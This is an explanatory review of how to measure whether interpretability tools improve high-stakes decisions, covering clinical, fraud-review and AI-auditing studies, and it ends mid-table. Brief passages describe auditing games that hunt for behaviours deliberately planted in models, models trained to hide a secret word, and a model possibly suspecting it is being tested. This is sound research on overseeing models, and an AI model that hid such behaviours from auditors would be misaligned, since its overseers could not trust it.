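# The practical value of interpretability tools in high-stakes decisions, and how to measure it

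## Interpretability tools and the decisions they are meant to inform

Interpretability tools are methods that explain why an AI model produced an output or that read information from its internal workings. Most modern AI models are neural networks, which use millions or billions of learned numbers to turn an input into an answer. A developer can inspect every one of those numbers and still not know why the model gave its answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out why, and they often justify the work by the decisions it should improve, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a lender's refusal, or an AI company's choice to release a model. But an explanation can be accurate and well liked by its readers without changing any of those decisions.

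A doctor treating a patient with acute respiratory failure may have to decide whether the cause is pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), because the treatments differ. A model might classify the patient's chest X-ray as pneumonia and produce a heat map that colours part of the left lung red. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported on a randomized experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to choose among these diagnoses. Some clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations, and others saw the predictions alone.

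The heat map helps patients only if several conditions hold. The red patch has to mark the evidence the model actually used. The doctor has to be able to read the map and learn something from it that she did not already know from the word "pneumonia" and the patient's chart. She also needs another option, such as ordering a further test or treating for heart failure, and she has to choose it in the right cases. If the map leads her to reject correct advice as often as wrong advice, her patients gain nothing from it.

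### What the tools take in and give out

A feature attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it pushed the model's output up or down. In an invented example, a model puts a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month at 30%, against an average of 10%. An attribution might divide the 20-point difference into +15 points for two earlier admissions, +10 for poor kidney function and −5 for the patient's age. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. A feature's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. LIME, the other, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* classes both as model-agnostic, meaning that they work with many types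 of model. In their general form, they are also black-box tools, which need only a model's inputs and outputs.

A saliency map shows feature attributions for an image as a heat map laid over it. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a network that detects left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The map for this network should highlight the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the heart trace. According to the paper, saliency maps are better suited to revealing that a model is focusing on the wrong features than to explaining the model properly. It cites a review of models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of these models relied on features outside the lungs, such as the marker of a portable X-ray machine, which meant the patient was probably sicker to begin with. Maps can also be unstable.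 According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, moving an electrode lead slightly can shift the highlighted region a long way without changing the prediction.

Some models can be interpreted without a separate tool. A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* classifies both as inherently explainable. Anyone can see the exact rule by reading the weights or questions, whereas SHAP and LIME summarize a model's rule. These models suit tables with a modest number of variables, but developers generally use neural networks for X-rays and text.

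White-box tools use a model's internals, mainly its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that detects one property. For example, a developer might collect activations from a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack and a thousand harmless requests, and train a probe to tell them apart. The probe can then use the activations from a new request to estimate the probability that it is a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe detects only the property labelled in its training examples.

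A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features from a large learned dictionary, with only a few active at once. The features are unlabelled until a person or another model reads the texts on which each is most active and writes down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point to a weakness at each stage. Training rewards a good reconstruction of the activation, which doesn't require the features to be readable. And a label may predict when a feature is active only because it names something correlated with what the feature does.

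Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, complete a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". When they added a direction built to replace the rabbit with a mouse, the steering succeeded about half of the time, occasionally with odd phrasing. Steering can therefore test an explanation as well as control behaviour, since altering a direction that represents the planned rhyme should change the rhyme.

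Newer tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it takes as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave their oracle activations from models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever using it, and asked for the word. Such answers are tricky to score because the oracle may merely reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. When it occurs, an investigator could have read the text instead.

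A natural-language autoencoder takes one activation and writes a short description of it, without needing a question. During training, a second network has to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the first network earns a reward for descriptions that make this possible. The descriptions can include invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain it. The company's researchers therefore read for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for each activation. Šekrst and Geld object more fundamentally that a description can hold enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model. A false claim that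 the model suspects a test is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which can be checked against the original text.

### What counts as practical value

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if its findings inform actions toward goals outside interpretability research. Actions here are human decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise". Under this definition, a doctor who would have prescribed antibiotics anyway, but now does so more confidently, has taken no new action. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, applies much the same test in its first question about any medical AI tool, "What decision does it change?"

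Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness ranges from a vague remark that a finding could inform safety research to exact instructions. Validation ranges from an untested idea to measured effects on something that other researchers and users care about.

A case from Anthropic fits the definition fairly well. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it represented the user as a native speaker of that other language. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. This is a concrete finding about training data that a developer can act on. However, a single case cannot show whether the team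 would have missed the faulty examples without the tool.

An interpretability tool may also change a decision for the worse. Orgad and colleagues write only that actions "ideally" lead to improvements, so a tool that misleads its users could meet their definition. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not restore their accuracy. Heat maps may also encourage overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that the maps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artefacts, and that clinicians may infer from them a mechanism that does not exist.

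Counting the decisions a tool changes is not enough to measure its value, because some changes are for the worse. Suppose a heat map alters the diagnosis in 10 of 100 patients, six times from wrong to right and four times from right to wrong. The net gain is two correct diagnoses. Users' approval is an even weaker guide. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations, after excluding 90 other papers because no health professional took part in the evaluation. Attribution-based explanations, which include heat maps, tended to improve clinicians' perceptions, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

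### What makes a decision high-stakes

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that explanations are unnecessary for systems whose errors have no significant consequences, and for systems that people trust because they have been studied and tested thoroughly in practice. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance presumably qualifies because it is well tested, since its failures can have serious consequences.

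Errors in high-stakes decisions can do serious harm, and some kinds of error usually do more harm than others. A missed pneumonia can kill, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less harm. A bank loses money when it lets a fraudulent payment through, but annoys a customer when it blocks an honest one. Two tools that prevent the same number of errors can therefore differ widely in value. The person who makes an error is often not the one harmed by it, which is why *From Algorithm to Bedside* has clinicians ask who would be harmed by each kind of mistake.

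Decisions also differ in how hard they are to reverse. A bank can lift a block on a card after a phone call, but a doctor cannot take back a dose, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) cannot recall the copies. When a decision is easy to undo, people can wait for the outcome and correct themselves. Information about a model's workings is most likely to be worth the effort of getting it when the decision is hard to undo, because people then have to judge the model beforehand.

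### Who acts

The same finding can be useless to one person and valuable to another because they can make different decisions. The table adapts a list by Orgad and colleagues and adds the people the model makes predictions about, a group discussed in older research on explanation.

| Who acts | Decisions open to them | What they need from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds the model | Remove training data, alter or retrain the model, hold back a release | Findings about particular training examples or internal features |
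| Deployer, who puts it to use | Adopt or reject the model, limit its use, send doubtful cases to a person | Explanations of errors and warnings of likely failure |
| Expert user, such as a doctor or fraud analyst | Accept or override one output, order further checks | Reasons in the terms of the profession |
| Affected person, such as a loan applicant | Contest the result, or change something and apply again | The factors behind the result, and which of them the person can change |
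| Auditor or regulator | Approve the system, demand changes, enforce a rule | Summaries of how the whole system behaves |

If a heat map highlights the printed marker on an X-ray, a radiologist can discount that one prediction. A developer who sees the same pattern across a thousand X-rays can crop out the markers and retrain the model, which helps later patients. A tool that does little in the clinic may therefore still be useful before the model reaches a hospital.

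Access to the model also limits the choice of tool. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering require a model's weights and activations, which the developers of many leading models do not release. A hospital or outside auditor that can see only such a model's inputs and outputs must use black-box tools. Time matters too. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision, where the user must understand an explanation quickly, with scientific work, where the user may have hours to do so.

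### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests of interpretability methods by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, or experts do a shortened version of it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports such an experiment, in which intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients presented on a screen. For some patients they saw no recommendation, for others an AI system's recommendation, and for others the recommendation with an explanation of which features had mattered. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to testing how a method affects real decisions.

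Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often without special training, on a simplified task. In one version, a volunteer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. This is cheap enough to run with many people, and it tests whether the explanation conveys how the model behaves. However, a volunteer could predict every output correctly without knowing when the model is wrong, which is what the doctor needs to know.

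Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations with a formula, without human participants. For natural-language autoencoders, the usual score is the share of the variation in activations that the second network recovers from the written descriptions. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or explanation being scored. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supports this caution with the finding that, during long training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for some purposes, such as working out the period in which an author wrote.

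The scheme dates from 2017 and was designed for human users, but users are no longer always human. In an auditing game, investigators search for a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one in which the investigator was an AI agent. Strictly applied, the scheme would group this test with the formulas, because no human took part. Yet the score depended on whether the investigator found the root cause of the model's behaviour, which is much closer to an auditor's real task than any measure of reconstruction.

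## How the practical effect of a tool is measured

People who get an explanation from an interpretability tool usually get the model's prediction as well. If a doctor's diagnoses improve when she sees heat maps alongside predictions such as "pneumonia", the predictions alone may explain the improvement. To find out what the heat maps added, researchers have to compare diagnoses made with and without them while keeping everything else the same, including the predictions.

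### The arms of an experiment

A full experiment has four conditions, or arms, which differ only in what the decision maker sees.

| What the decision maker sees | What a study cannot tell without this arm |
|---|---|
| The case alone | Whether the model helps at all |
| The case and the model's output | Whether a gain comes from the explanation or from the output |
| The case, the output and the explanation | Whether the tool has any effect |
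| The case, the output and a meaningless explanation | Whether a gain comes from what the explanation contains or from its mere presence |

The uplift from an explanation is the result when people see both the output and the explanation, minus the result when they see the output alone. A meaningless explanation can serve as a placebo, such as a heat map that highlights words at random or a sentence that sounds like a reason but gives none.

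Researchers should randomly assign what each participant sees. If doctors could choose, the more careful ones might ask for explanations, and researchers would mistake their skill for an effect of the tool. Some studies assign each participant to a single arm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did this with science and mathematics problems, and one of its five arms showed only the AI's answer. Other studies have each participant work in several arms on different cases, so that differences in skill between people matter less.

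Meaningless explanations can have large effects. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The content of the real maps therefore added an estimated 3 points or so, and with intervals this wide the true effect could be zero. Without the random maps for comparison, readers might have credited all 10 points to the model's reasons. The participants were poor at the task on their own, so anything that made them follow the model more often may have helped.

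Extra text can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations raised confidence, but the study found no improvement in accuracy on any of five tasks. A comparison with meaningless explanations showed that the rise in confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. The judges were language models standing in for human readers, so the result may not apply to people. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises studies with human participants in which meaningless explanations increased agreement with an AI classifier or led to misplaced trust. The review in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that even a description of a system can bias how users rate it.

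### An anaesthesia study with a missing arm

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of Prescience, a system that estimates a patient's risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood that can damage the heart and brain. Prescience uses hospital records and operating-room sensors, and shows which factors raise or lower its estimate. In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times the usual level, which the display broke down into a high body mass index (×1.9), a low volume of air per breath (×1.4), a normal pulse (×0.75) and everything else (×1.2).

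Five practising anaesthesiologists reviewed recorded operations on a screen. They estimated the risk of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) for 198 patients before surgery, and the risk of it occurring within the next five minutes at 523 moments during surgery. For about half of the cases they saw Prescience's risk estimate and explanation along with the patient data, and for the rest they saw only the patient data. The researchers scored the anaesthesiologists' estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

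With Prescience, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 during surgery. These are large gains, but no arm of the study gave doctors the risk without the explanation, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the list of factors.

The model's own scores make it even harder to guess how much the explanations contributed. Prescience scored 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it, so a doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the model's estimate would have scored higher than the doctors who had both. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors departed from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded doctors to accept good estimates they would otherwise have distrusted. They may also have had no effect, or given doctors reasons to reject estimates they should have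 accepted. The study supports a claim about Prescience as a whole, but it is not evidence that explanations help.

The study also could not detect whether the explanations helped doctors choose treatments, which may be their main benefit. About 20% of the model's prediction rests on drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls. A doctor who learns that a low volume of air per breath is driving the risk can raise the volume, but she could not learn this from the risk estimate alone. The participants only estimated risks and treated no one, so an explanation that improved the choice of treatment without improving the estimate would have shown no benefit.

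Lundberg and colleagues calculate that, with Prescience, doctors in the United States could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes of hypoxaemia a year. This assumes that they now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with the tool, and they may not be able to prevent every episode they anticipate. The study's on-screen test also differed from work in an operating room. *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning* (2017) notes that the anaesthesiologists in its own computer-based comparison could not examine the patient and do not train to forecast hypoxaemia. When the journal version of the Prescience study appeared, the University of Washington (2018) described the system as not quite ready for operating rooms.

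A trial during real operations can measure what happens to patients. The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial of a system that warned of low blood pressure. The median time patients spent with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes when doctors had the warnings and 32.7 minutes under standard care. This is much stronger evidence of a practical effect, although a comparison with standard care measures only the effect of the whole system. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review by Wang, Song and Wang (2026), found that anaesthesia still has no standard way to evaluate explanations.

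### The value of an explanation in decision theory

An experiment shows how much people gained from an explanation, but not how much they could have gained. Decision theory gives a way to calculate this. Guo and colleagues describe a decision by the possible states of the world, the actions available, a utility that scores each action in each state, and the probability of each state before any evidence comes in. They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the evidence relates to the truth and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Write R(V) for the average utility this reasoner achieves with evidence V. The value of an explanation is then the best expected utility attainable with it minus the best attainable without it:

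value of the explanation = R(input, output, explanation) − R(input, output)

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of patients have the disease. Without further evidence, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray, read perfectly, sorts the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and the other with a 10% chance. The best policy is then to biopsy only the high-risk group, which scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the X-ray is worth 0.10.

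The ideal reasoner could work out for herself any heat map computed from the X-ray and the model's prediction, so seeing it cannot move any patient from one group to the other. Guo and colleagues prove that the value in the formula above is zero for any explanation that is a function of the input and the output. By the same argument, the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has everything the model used. White-box tools have a similar limit, since they can improve a forecast of a model's behaviour only where questioning the model leaves some of that behaviour unpredicted.

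Real doctors gain from explanations because they fall short of the ideal in several ways, which Guo and colleagues describe. A doctor may miss information in the evidence. For example, a tired radiologist may overlook a faint shadow, which a heat map can make easier to find. She may also read the evidence correctly but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation can help her judge whether to trust the prediction. However, someone who knows nothing about how the evidence relates to the disease has no basis for judging the explanation. It can help her only if it directly reveals something about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

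The theorem also assumes that the decision maker sees the whole input. If a doctor sees only a risk score, an explanation that mentions a test result gives her new information, which could help even an ideal reasoner.

Because the simple formula gives zero whenever the reasoner has the input and the output, Guo and colleagues define three other quantities. The theoretic value of explanation is R(input) − R(no evidence), the most that anyone could gain by using the evidence in each case instead of treating all cases alike. In the biopsy example, it is 0.10. This value depends on the task, not the explanation, and if it is close to zero, no explanation can help much with that task.

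The human-complementary value is how much the input could improve on what people already achieve, R(input, human decisions) − R(human decisions). In both terms, the ideal reasoner learns what the person decided unaided and makes the best use of it. Suppose, without help, the doctor biopsies half of the high-risk group and nobody else. That is a quarter of all patients, so her score is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55. An explanation can then add at most 0.05.

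The behavioural value of an explanation is the average utility of real decisions made with it minus the average utility of those made without it, as measured in an experiment. If heat maps lead the doctor to biopsy 35% of all patients, still only from the high-risk group, her score rises from 0.55 to 0.57. The behavioural value is then 0.02, out of a possible 0.05. It can also be negative.

The comparison helps explain why some experiments find no effect. In two other experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people classified product reviews as positive or negative, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what the participants' own decisions already reflected. The researchers could have discovered this before the full study by running a cheap pilot without explanations.

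### Costs, base rates and time

All these quantities depend on the choice of utility function, and accuracy is often a poor choice because it counts every error equally. In the following invented example, reviewers check 1,000 cases, of which 150 are positive (for example, diseased patients or fraudulent payments). A miss lowers utility by 10 and a false alarm lowers it by 1.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
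|---|---|---|
| Misses | 75 | 85 |
| False alarms | 100 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| Total cost | 850 | 910 |

The explanations prevent 40 false alarms and cause 10 extra misses. Accuracy rises by three points, but the reviewers' errors do more harm in total. The explanations reduce total harm only if a miss is less than four times as harmful as a false alarm, which is not the case here. Readers can't check this condition if a study reports only accuracy. Researchers who study card fraud can measure the errors in money, using percent dollar regret.

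Participants also need to know how much each kind of error counts. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects to studies that give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Reviewers who believed that all errors were equally bad would have been right to accept the trade-off in the table, so their extra misses would reflect the instructions rather than a failure to understand the explanations.

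The base rate, the share of cases that are positive, can also reverse a result. In the table, explanations raise the miss rate from 50% to 57% of positive cases and lower the false-alarm rate from about 12% to 7% of negative ones. If people erred at the same rates in a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, explanations would lower accuracy from 69% to 68%. If only 1% of cases were positive, explanations would reduce the total cost from about 167 to 127. The assumption of constant error rates is doubtful, since people who rarely see a positive case may become less alert to one.

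Test sets often contain far more positive cases than real work does. Lundberg and colleagues chose theirs so that hypoxaemia occurred in about half of the operations and soon after about a third of the tested moments during surgery. They also left out borderline drops in oxygen. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, does not itself depend on the base rate, but it does not show how many false alarms a doctor would face for each real event. Such choices can change a study's conclusion. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated an earlier fraud experiment under more realistic conditions, reached drastically different conclusions, and found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

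A study should also record how long each decision takes, or give every arm the same total time, because explanations take time to read. If an explanation lengthens a review from 60 to 75 seconds, staff who used to check 1,000 cases can check only 800 in the same time, and the comparison should include the harm in the 200 unchecked cases. Time is more limited in an operating room. Prescience made predictions five minutes ahead, so a doctor who spent one of those minutes on the explanation would lose a fifth of her time to act.

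### Reliance on right and wrong advice

To measure overreliance, researchers need cases in which they know the model is wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of those cases in which people followed the model's advice. The underreliance rate is the share of cases with correct advice in which people rejected it. If researchers pool the two sets of cases, they can mistake a greater tendency to follow advice for better judgement.

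Suppose a model gives correct advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people follow 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 72 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 72 of the correct recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones, so they decide 78 correctly. But overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, rises from 40% to 70%. If people followed correct and wrong recommendations at the same rates with a model that was right only half the time, explanations would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 60%.

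*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations seem to have made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

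A person can agree with a model without relying on it, because she may have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore have participants answer both before and after they see the model's advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often participants switch to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why both measures are necessary. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

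A drawback of the two-step design is that people must commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas a doctor at work may see the patient's scan and the model's output at the same time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. Novices also took part in 20 of the 22, so the findings may not hold for experts.

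Asking people how far they trust a system is much easier than testing their decisions, but it doesn't show whether they rely on the system well. Trust is an attitude toward the system as a whole, while good reliance depends on telling its right answers from its wrong ones in each case. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI (r = 0.43), which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether they followed it at the right times. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for assigning papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods considered them helpful, yet they made worse decisions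 than people who saw only the model's prediction.

### How many cases and how many people

The effects of explanations are often small, so studies need many decisions to detect them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 85.5% in the example above, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 2,300 independent decisions in each arm. The increase in misses is harder to detect because only positive cases can be missed. Detecting it takes about 870 positive cases per arm, or 5,800 cases per arm if 15% are positive. This is why researchers fill their test sets with positive cases, despite the distortion. Overreliance is hard to detect for a similar reason, since it can only be measured on cases the model gets wrong, and a good model is seldom wrong.

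Decisions by the same person are not independent, so a thousand decisions by five doctors are weak evidence about doctors in general. Lundberg and colleagues calculated their significance levels by resampling the cases, which tests whether the result would hold for other cases but not whether it would hold for other anaesthesiologists. Of their five anaesthesiologists, three had help with one half of the cases and two had help with the other half.

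A small study that finds no effect does not prove that there is none. Lukassen and colleagues therefore decided in advance that effects within roughly five percentage points either way were too small to matter. They accepted that an explanation had no practical effect only if there was at least a 95% probability that its effect lay in that range. When they compared judges who had every kind of information with judges who had only the basic data, that probability was 35%, so the comparison was largely inconclusive.

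### When a randomised trial is impossible

Some decisions can't be studied with a randomised trial. A company decides only once whether to release a particular model, so it can't compare the decision with and without the tool. It would be unethical for a hospital to show surgeons random heat maps during real operations as a control. In other cases there may be too few experts for a trial, or too few of the rare events that the tool should help them catch.

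Replaying old cases, as the Prescience study did, is often the best substitute for a trial on live ones. Researchers know how each case ended, can assign explanations at random and put no patient at risk, but the participants' decisions have no real consequences. An organisation that plans to introduce a tool anyway can give it to departments one after another in random order, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Comparing the months before and after is weaker, because staff, cases and the model may also change. For one-off decisions about an AI model, researchers can run auditing games on several models and count how often investigators find the planted behaviour with and without the tool, though planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones.

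Researchers can also test explanations on software instead of people. Chen and Talwalkar describe simulated users, which are machine-learning models trained to make the correct decision from the same information a person would see. If such a model does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little information relevant to the decision. This test can rule out weak methods before researchers recruit participants, but it does not reproduce how people interpret an explanation or when they follow it blindly. Testing volunteers on an easier proxy task has a similar weakness, because success on that task may not carry over to the real decision.

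In a small audit, Guo and colleagues had a language model judge from samples of text whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of the five most important sparse-autoencoder features raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, but a description of only the top feature did not raise it. Guo and colleagues calculated that three features contained nearly all the useful information, yet descriptions of three features raised accuracy by only 2 points. This suggests that the judge left much of the information unused, and a human auditor might use more of it or less.

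## Reviewing card payments for fraud

Card payment review is easier to study in experiments that compare conditions than most high-stakes work is. Analysts make the same decision many times a day, the merchant later learns which payments were fraudulent, and researchers can estimate roughly how much each error costs. Two experiments tested the same three explanation methods with the same analysts at the same online retailer. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The first experiment seemed to show that explanations helped analysts who were using a model's fraud score. In the second, which copied the real job more closely, analysts were slower with explanations and did not make better decisions.

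### The analysts' job

The retailer's model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The system approves payments that score below 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3%). Analysts review the payments in between, where the model's predictions are least certain. They see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who investigates further and may contact the customer.

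In both experiments, each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it marked in red and those that lowered it in green. The lists came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, which follows a payment through each tree and records how each question changes the prediction.

### An apparent benefit in 2021

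Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts 1,300 past payments from the review band, resampled so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could approve or decline each payment but not escalate it. The main measures were accuracy and time.

| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
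|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model. When they saw only its score, they were right about half the time. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, recovering much of the accuracy lost by seeing the score, but none of these gains was statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold. The largest gain, 8.7 points with SHAP, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18 points before correcting for testing three methods.

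The three methods also produced quite different explanations for the same scores. LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 24% of their listed features in common. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, and one appeared in 90% of its lists. Yet the study found no significant difference in the analysts' accuracy between the methods, which suggests that the content of the lists didn't matter much to their decisions.

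### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy ignores both the kind of error and the size of the payment. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues instead used percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

A legitimate $100 order is worth more than $100 because the customer may come back. This retailer's customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, and the researchers valued their future purchases over several years at λ = 3 times the current payment. This makes the order worth $100 + 3 × $100 = $400.

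Declining this order costs the merchant less, on average, than the full $400. The customer may use another card, so the researchers assumed that the merchant loses the sale with probability β = 0.5. They set the probability of losing the customer's future purchases at δ = 0.1, because the retailer was confident that most customers would stay. The expected loss is 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80.

If an analyst approves a fraudulent $100 order, the real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back. The merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Lax checks may also attract more fraudsters, and card processors can penalise merchants with high fraud rates. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the merchant's total loss at α = 3 times the payment, or $300 for this order. The merchant neither earns nor loses anything when an analyst declines a fraudulent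 order.

For payments of value v, the measure is then:

percent dollar regret = 100 × [sum of αv over approved frauds + sum of (β + δλ)v over declined honest payments] ÷ [sum of (1 + λ)v over all honest payments]

Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, and 15 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $300 and a blocked honest order costs $80, so an analyst should decline a payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 80 ÷ (300 + 80), or about 21%. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. One mistake of each kind would cost $380, a regret of 1.1% of that amount. Approving everything would be correct for 85% of the payments but would cost 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13.2%.

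### Seven arms in the second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the fraud rate at the 15% found in the review band and allowed analysts to escalate payments. They assumed a senior analyst would always decide correctly but would take another 600 seconds, which they added to the decision time. Each of the seven arms had 500 payments.

Two of the arms were placebos. In one, the explanation listed features chosen at random from the model's full set. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the card number or the seconds in the payment's timestamp, and coloured them red or green at random.

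| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
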